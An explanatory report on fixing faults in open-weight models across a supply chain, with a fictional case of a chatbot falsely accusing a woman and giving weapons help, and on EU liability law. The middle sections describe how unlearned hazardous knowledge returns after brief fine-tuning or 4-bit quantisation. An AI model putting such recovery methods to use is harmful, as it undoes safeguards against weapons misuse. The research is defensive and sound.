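Google's withdrawal of Gemma from AI Studio left other copies in use. According to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, Gemma invented links to news articles when asked whether she had been accused of rape. Google replied that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers, and that nobody should use it for factual questions (Fortune, 2025). It withdrew the model from AI Studio to prevent confusion but kept it available to developers through an API (Android Authority).

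The withdrawal did not affect anyone who had already downloaded Gemma, so it may have inconvenienced the wrong people. VentureBeat warned developers to save their projects in case a model they rely on disappears from a company's platform.

Blackburn published a second letter on 21 November 2025. According to Blackburn, Google had argued that such errors are unavoidable in language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough. The senator replied that Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent crimes when asked the same question, so Google must know how to prevent such errors. Gemini's better answer is good evidence that Google could offer a safer service, but weaker evidence that it could have repaired Gemma, because Gemini is a different model and Google can put filters around it.

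Gemma did not go away. In May 2026 Google's own page on Hugging Face still featured the Gemma family.

### Whether a repaired base model repairs its derived models

C's model is a separate file, so it stays exactly as it was when A publishes a repaired base model. In simplified form, C's weights are

C's weights = A's old weights + C's changes.

The old weights, with their fault, remain part of that sum until C acts. The work C has to do depends on how it made the derived model. CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d'IA en source ouverte* lists four common methods: fine-tuning, compression, adapters and merging. People also train new models on the answers of old ones.

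| Derived model | What its owner can do after A's repair |
|---|---|
| Adapter kept in its own file | Use it with the new base model, and test whether it still works well |
| Fine-tuned model | Repeat the fine-tuning on the new base model |
| Compressed model | Compress the new base model |
| Merged model | Merge again with the new weights, and check the other parents for the same fault |
| Model trained on another model's answers | Repair it separately, because it may contain none of A's weights |

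C may be able to repair its fine-tuned model without more training. If A's repair changed A's weights by an amount *R*, C can add *R* to its own weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) proposes this for companies that still control a model after fine-tuning it. They would save the unlearning change and apply it again after fine-tuning. A could publish *R* for everyone who has built on its model, but each of them would have to test the result, because their own changes may interfere with A's.

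Every method in the table needs someone who still maintains the derived model, but many people upload a model once and never return to it. Graßhoff and colleagues add that the link to the original weakens as more models contribute to a descendant, so passing on A's update does not guarantee erasure further down the chain. They suggest that a company further along the chain may sometimes be better able to make the repair, for example if the developer lacks the money. C might therefore have to unlearn the fault in its own model without waiting for A.

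### How removed knowledge comes back

Someone else can also undo a repair by altering the model. Many unlearning methods make the knowledge hard to use without destroying it, and later changes to the weights can make it usable again.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Deeb and Roger showed this. The tester splits the facts to be removed into two groups. After the model has unlearned both, the tester retrains it on one group and asks it about the other. If the second group returns too, the model must have kept it, since the retraining didn't include it. With the best unlearning methods of the time, more than 88% of the knowledge came back.

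*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) shows that the problem persists. Nearly all of a model's performance on a test of hazardous biology returned after 200 steps of further training. For the older methods it compared, training on Wikipedia articles was enough to restore it, which fits what *Deep Ignorance* found about safeguards added after training.

*DurableUn* (2026) gives figures for an even shorter run, 50 steps on 200 general examples unrelated to the removed material. With one method, the model's accuracy on that material rose from 2.8% to 43.6%. With two others it rose from 1.1% to 22.2% and from 3.7% to 11.3%. With the paper's own method it fell from 4% to zero, but at the same settings the model seems to have scored only 4.5% on the material it was supposed to *keep*, and removed material is less likely to return when a model has forgotten nearly everything.

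Compression can have a similar effect. Companies often store each weight less precisely so that a model needs fewer chips, a step called *quantisation*. If this step rounded every weight to the nearest tenth, and unlearning had moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values would become 0.3 and the change would be lost. Real methods are more refined, but a 4-bit format still allows only 16 possible values within each block of weights, so small changes can easily disappear.

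*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with discovering that compressing a model can undo unlearning, and calls this one of the easiest ways to do so. It needs no special prompts and no access to the removed material. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds that compression damages the forgetting more than the model's general usefulness. The company that compresses the model may therefore not notice that the unlearning has weakened.

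Newer methods resist compression better, though unevenly. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, the score for word-for-word recall of removed news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8 after 4-bit compression, while the score for removed books barely changed. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of removed knowledge at 4 or 8 bits, only some loss of general ability. In *RepSelect* (2026), compression and harmless fine-tuning raised the probability of the removed answers by at most 0.1 percentage points. Training on closely related material was the strongest attack on every method in that study.

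These results justify some trust in the better methods to prevent accidents, but much less to stop a person who sets out to recover the knowledge. They also make it unwise to rely on a developer's test of its own version, so if inference host D serves a compressed copy of C's model, somebody has to test that copy.

### What each party can check

The best comparison is between the repaired model and a *reference model*, one that never saw the material. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a set of tests for models that handle images as well as text, trains both models on the removed material for the same length of time. If the repaired model learns much faster than the reference model, it probably still holds some of the material. Its performance after unlimited training proves little, since almost any model can learn the material from scratch.

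Building a true reference model for a model of A's size means retraining without the material, which would cost about $9 million, and a company that could afford that would not need unlearning. A can instead run the comparison on a small model and hope that the large one behaves the same way.

A low score after a repair can also mislead. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measures of unlearning on 150 models and found that some scores dropped in many models after compression. If compression damages a model, it answers all questions worse, which can look like forgetting. *Open-MMUnlearning* therefore also tests the model on similar material it was supposed to keep. Some of the more thorough measures examine the model's internal signals as it runs, so someone who can only read its answers cannot use them.

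| Access | Who has it in the fictional chain | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The woman, the safety tester, application builder E | Whether the fault appears in use |
| Weights | Repository host B, C, D and anyone who downloads the model | Whether the fault returns after compression or fine-tuning; signals inside the model |
| Weights, training data and money to retrain | A | Whether the model behaves like one that never saw the material |

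Outsiders can check a closed model only by the means in the first row, which are the weakest, even though the person with the strongest reason to check a repair is an outsider.

The French project PANAME is trying to make the checks for personal data cheaper and more uniform. According to CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), CNIL started it in June 2025 with the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, a government team of digital specialists called PEReN and a research project on privacy. Researchers have published many ways of extracting training data, but most are experiments that a small company could not easily run. The partners planned to build a free, at least partly open-source software library of such tests within 18 months.

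In early 2026, CNIL sought volunteers to try the library. The application form in its *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) shows how much access the tests may need. Organisations state whether they can load their model directly, offer an API or supply stored predictions, and whether they can provide the model's internal values as well as its answers. The form also requests *shadow models*, stand-ins that some tests use for comparison. Trials were due to run from April to June, with publication in the autumn, but the library does not seem to have come out by early December.

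PANAME would help a hospital check whether its model leaks patients' records. It would be less useful to the woman whom E's chatbot calls a criminal, because it looks for traces of the training data and the accusation was never in that data. CNIL also told the volunteers not to base decisions about individuals on the trial results.

### What 300 clean answers prove

A party that can only read answers can still measure how often a fault appears. E got 300 clean answers after adding its filter. If the tests are independent, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible is the one that would give such a result 5% of the time:

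(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

E can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When no test fails, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. If one of the 300 answers had contained the accusation, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

A 1% failure rate would mean about 10,000 accusations in a million similar queries. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show whether it is. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 answers would pass a 300-question test 97% of the time and still produce around 100 accusations in a million queries.

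Whether a failure rate below 1% is good enough depends on the complaint. Few people will ever ask about a woman who isn't a public figure, so that rate may mean only a handful of false answers about her. But someone who wants help with a weapon can keep asking, and at a failure rate of 1%, 100 attempts give them a 63% chance of at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

A tester needs about 3 million clean answers to bring the limit down to one in a million. Generating them would take about 146 chip-hours and cost $292, assuming a 70-billion-weight model, 500-token answers, and the chip speed and price used earlier. Having a smaller model read them would add $33. A large company could afford this even at ten times the price. But the reading model would also make mistakes, and when real failures are this rare, its mistakes could easily outnumber them.

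Asking one question 300 times measures the failure rate only for that question. The woman's neighbours may phrase it differently or ask in another language, so a better test draws its questions from the ways people ask. The result also covers only the version and settings that E tested, so it no longer applies once C fine-tunes the model again or D compresses it.

### After the repair in the fictional chain

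C rebuilds its model on A's repaired weights by 8 October, and D compresses C's new model to 4 bits and starts running it a week later.

E switches off its filter and web search in a test copy of the chatbot and asks about the woman in 300 new conversations. The accusation appears in nine. E then runs C's uncompressed weights on a rented machine, and the accusation appears in none of 300 conversations, so the compression has evidently undone part of the repair. D moves to an 8-bit version, which also gives 300 answers without the accusation. E keeps the filter anyway, because it costs almost nothing and the true rate of the accusation could still be close to 1%.

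A looks up its old model in Genmod and finds 40 other derived models. It writes to the people who uploaded them, and 11 reply. B puts a warning on A's old download page, but it has no grounds to take down the 29 models whose uploaders didn't reply, because nobody has shown that those models have the fault. A could test them itself for a few dollars each.

Genmod does not list the letting agency that downloaded A's original weights in the spring and uses them to write short profiles of prospective tenants. The agency has never published its version or heard of the repair. When the woman applies for a flat, the agency turns her down without giving a reason.

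## Who is liable when the knowledge is not removed

Repairing the model will not get the woman the home that the letting agency refused her. She needs compensation, and the company that can change the weights may not be the one that owes it. People injured in an attack planned with a chatbot's help would face the same problem, with more at stake.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product causes, including injuries, even if the manufacturer was careful. It covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

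According to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which left lawyers arguing over whether software was a product. Those products probably include every version in the fictional chain, since the last one came out in October. The examples below therefore assume that the same chain starts in January 2027.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

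Under the European Union's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024), software is now a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. The directive's introductory recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers, and anyone who puts their own name on a product that somebody else made is also a manufacturer. Application builder E is therefore the manufacturer of its chatbot, although it has never held the model's weights.

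The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer that built it in.

| Party | Likely position under the directive | A way to avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Maker of a component, the base model | Prove that the defect came from the design of E's chatbot |
| Repository host B | A distributor at most | Name the supplier within a month of the victim's request |
| Fine-tuner C | Maker of the derived model | Prove that the defect lies in a part it did not change |
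| Inference host D | Provider of a service the chatbot cannot work without | Show that its service was not defective |
| Application builder E | Manufacturer of the chatbot | Show that the chatbot was as safe as the public could expect |

D's liability depends on what it does to the model. When D compressed C's weights to 4 bits, the false accusation came back. If compression had instead undone C's refusal training, D's own work would have made the chatbot dangerous.

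A company that *substantially modifies* a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer too. Unless product safety rules set their own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. The amount of computing doesn't matter, so C could be liable for a $600 training run far below the AI Act's threshold.

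C's best defence is that the fault was already in A's model. This is easier to prove if C published an adapter, because C can test A's model without the adapter. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every weight, which makes it hard to identify a part that C did not change.

### Missing updates

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A product remains under the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates for it.

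The developer of a closed model plainly has that control, whereas A can only offer repaired weights. Under the recitals, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing security update if the owner fails to install one that the manufacturer supplied. A's risk of liability is therefore much lower once it publishes a repair, and a company that ignores the repair will struggle to blame A.

The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but it removes one reason to withhold them, because releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

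### Volunteers and open-source software

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If C is a student who shares a model as a hobby, an injured person cannot claim compensation from C under the directive. If E builds the student's model into a paid chatbot, E is liable for defects in the model.

Supplying software free of charge does not make it non-commercial. Januschewsky, a software developer, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would count as non-commercial, though he is not certain. A large developer that publishes weights to promote its paid services would find it at least as hard to qualify. The recitals also describe open-source software as something users can freely use, modify and redistribute, so a model whose licence forbids certain uses might not count as open-source. A similar difficulty arises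 in US law. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, discusses open-source release and the storage of weights as limits on the scope of products liability.

### What an injured person has to prove

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. An outsider who can only read a chatbot's answers could rarely do this alone, so the directive makes proof easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, such as test results, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works inside. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

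A contract cannot limit a company's liability to the injured person. That person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but normally loses the right to sue ten years after the product went on the market.

### Harms outside the directive

The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not list damage to reputation, and its recitals add that purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

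The woman therefore has no claim under the directive for the accusation or the lost flat. If the accusation made her clinically depressed, she could claim for the illness and the resulting losses. E could still cite a recital stating that information is not a product. She would reply that E supplied software, which caused the harm by producing the answer. Her argument seems stronger, because the recital mentions e-books and media files, whose publishers choose the content, but no court has had the chance to apply the new text.

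Someone injured in an attack has suffered a kind of damage that qualifies for compensation, but it is hard to show that the chatbot was defective when the attacker deliberately misused it. A court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to refuse such requests. If so, the attacker's crime does not reduce the compensation the companies owe.

### Which countries are ready

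EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

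If a country is late in putting a directive into national law, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, although courts should interpret existing law in line with it where they can. The rules will also differ a little between countries. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, while Germany generally will. This difference matters for AI models because their dangerous abilities can stay hidden until somebody finds the right prompt.

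The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that the parties that usually support the Commission's president disagree about bringing such rules back.

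### Compensation for a false accusation

Data protection law fits the woman's case better. Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim for distress as well as financial loss if a controller breaks the rules. A processor is liable only if it breaks its own duties or ignores the controller's instructions. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice held that a person must show actual harm, not just a breach, though the harm does not have to be serious.

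Her best claim is probably against the letting agency, which chose to use the model to profile her and acted on a false result. She first has to find out that this happened, perhaps through an access request to the agency. Her claim against E is weaker because E added a filter two days after she wrote, and she would need to show that its earlier answers harmed her.

She could also sue for *defamation*, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Early cases over AI answers have had different outcomes. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Meta after its chatbot falsely placed him at the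 2021 Capitol riot, and Meta settled in August 2025. In September 2025 a Hamburg court provisionally banned xAI from repeating a false claim by its chatbot Grok about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group.

The woman's case differs importantly from Walters' in that the letting agency evidently believed the accusation. In England, the lost flat would help her show the serious harm to reputation that the law requires. She would still have trouble proving that A was at fault before her letter of 15 June. After that date A knew about the accusation, so any delay in acting would be easier to criticise.

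### US orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies destroy models as well as data. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photographs. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent, and paid $1.5 million. The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, required it to delete models developed with images from its face recognition system and also to tell third parties to do the same.

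Unlike a payment, these orders completely remove the knowledge from the copies they reach. But they require that a company obtained or used data unlawfully. The sports club's page and most scientific papers are lawful sources, so the orders offer little to the woman or the safety tester. The orders also didn't have to cover downloaded copies of a published model like A's.

### Responsibility based on control

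These laws leave gaps, and people disagree about which principle should fill them. Responsibility could fall on the model's maker, the cloud company, the company that customised the model or the user (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). People also disagree about whether a careful company should pay at all.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility by what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By that test, A is mainly responsible for the accusation, because A's base model produces it almost as often as C's model does. C is mainly responsible for the weapons help, because its fine-tuning weakened A's refusal training.

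A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, argues for a simpler rule under which whoever runs the model is liable for what the model does. If Anthropic runs Claude on Google's hardware, Anthropic is responsible, but if Google runs someone else's open-weight model, Google is. D would be liable for both complaints. The rule makes the defendant easy to identify, but it lets A and C ignore faults they introduced.

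It can also be hard to see which company controls a model's output. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, argue that accountability must cover the whole supply chain, because several companies that depend on one another produce the result together. They warn of an "accountability horizon" beyond which a company cannot see what others are doing. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of hidden instructions, where each company can add its own to a model and see only those, even though the combined instructions shape the model's answer.

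A company might avoid control, or avoid looking for faults, to escape liability. Lawmakers can reduce that temptation by judging companies on what they could have done. For example, under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that is able to supply updates counts as having control even if it never supplies them.

### Responsibility based on the cost of prevention

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. In the case of the lost flat, that is the letting agency, which could have asked the woman about the accusation before rejecting her. *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly concludes that American landlords who use discriminatory screening software remain liable for choosing and using it, even if its vendor is liable too.

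E's filter is the cheapest way to prevent the accusation, while refusal training by C or a classifier at D is the cheapest way to prevent the weapons help.

A measure that costs each company little can still be expensive in total. On the earlier estimates, checking a million answers with a second model costs $11 in computing, and a hundred attempts at unlearning cost less than $6,000. If about 550 applications each give a million answers, their filters together cost more than A's repair. A court that looks only at E would always choose the filter, and the fault would stay in the weights. A court should instead compare the costs across every product that uses the model, although it will often have to estimate how many there are.

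Strict standards may also drive away the companies best able to meet them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that holding specialised AI agents to a higher standard could lead OpenAI and Google to stop building them, leaving the work to companies with less money and less safe products. Compulsory insurance would partly address this, because an insurer would charge an unsafe company more and could pay claims if the company went bankrupt.

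### Responsibility based on profit

A company that earns money from a model could pay for the harm as a cost of business. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's work on unjust enrichment, a doctrine that lets courts take away profits a company made unfairly at other people's expense. Chau and He compare the owners of AI infrastructure to landlords. The comparison suits D better than B, because D collects payment for every answer and can cut off a customer, while B may store C's files for free.

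Profit is a poor measure of harm, though. E may have earned less than a cent from an answer that caused the woman to lose her home, and a volunteer can do great damage while earning nothing. The principle works better for deciding who should pay into an insurance scheme than for deciding who caused a particular loss.

### Joint liability and later settlement

Under *joint and several liability*, the injured person can claim the whole sum from any liable company, which then recovers the others' shares. The Product Liability Directive and the GDPR both use this approach. The European Union justifies it in the directive's recitals as protection for the injured person.

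Suppose an attacker uses E's chatbot to build a weapon that injures a man. A court awards him €300,000 and finds A, C and E liable, with shares of 30%, 50% and 20%. He can collect all of it from A, which can then claim €150,000 from C and €60,000 from E. If E is insolvent, the man still gets his money, but A may never recover the €60,000.

A will object that it is paying for a company it has never heard of. The usual reply is that companies can choose their partners and require them to carry insurance, while a victim can do neither. That is convincing for a closed model sold under contract, but less so for open weights, because A did not choose E, although A did choose to publish a model that anyone could build on.

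### A volunteer fine-tuner and an insolvent application builder

The principles diverge most when C is a volunteer or E has no money.

| Principle | False accusation | Weapons help | If C is a volunteer | If E is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Mainly A | Mainly C | C is still responsible | Little changes |
| Cheapest prevention | E, or A if many products share the fault | C or D | C is still responsible if the repair was cheap | D can filter in E's place |
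| Profit | E and D | E and D | C pays nothing | D pays |
| Joint liability | Every party at fault | Every party at fault | C owes the full sum unless the law exempts volunteers | The others cover E's share |

All four can hold a company liable if it does business with the model. They differ on whether a volunteer is liable, and there is a good argument on each side. Someone who shares work for free cannot afford a €300,000 judgment and may stop sharing. But the injured man's losses are the same whether or not the person who weakened the safeguards was paid. The directive exempts the volunteer and makes the company that sells the product pay instead, which works as long as that company has the money.

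Now suppose both that C is a volunteer and that E is insolvent. The directive does not apply to C, and E cannot pay. A argues that its own model was not defective, because it refused 58 of the 60 dangerous requests. If the court agrees, only D could be liable, and only if its service was defective, so the man may get nothing. The directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

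### The pressure on hosts to remove lawful models

Making B liable too could fill that gap, since B is easy to find and may have money. Suppose one stored model in 10,000 led to a €300,000 judgment against B. Each model would then cost B €30 on average, and B earns nothing from most of them. B would save money by deleting any model that looked risky, including biology models that hospitals use and image models that people use for satire. Hugging Face removed the model of Xi Jinping's singing voice even without the threat of liability.

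The directive avoids most of this pressure. Even if B counts as a distributor, it pays only when nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and B fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. Hosting immunity limits the pressure in a similar way. A narrower form of liability could cover harm that happens after B ignores a precise, well-supported notice. This would give B a reason to deal with the model named in the notice without encouraging it to delete others.
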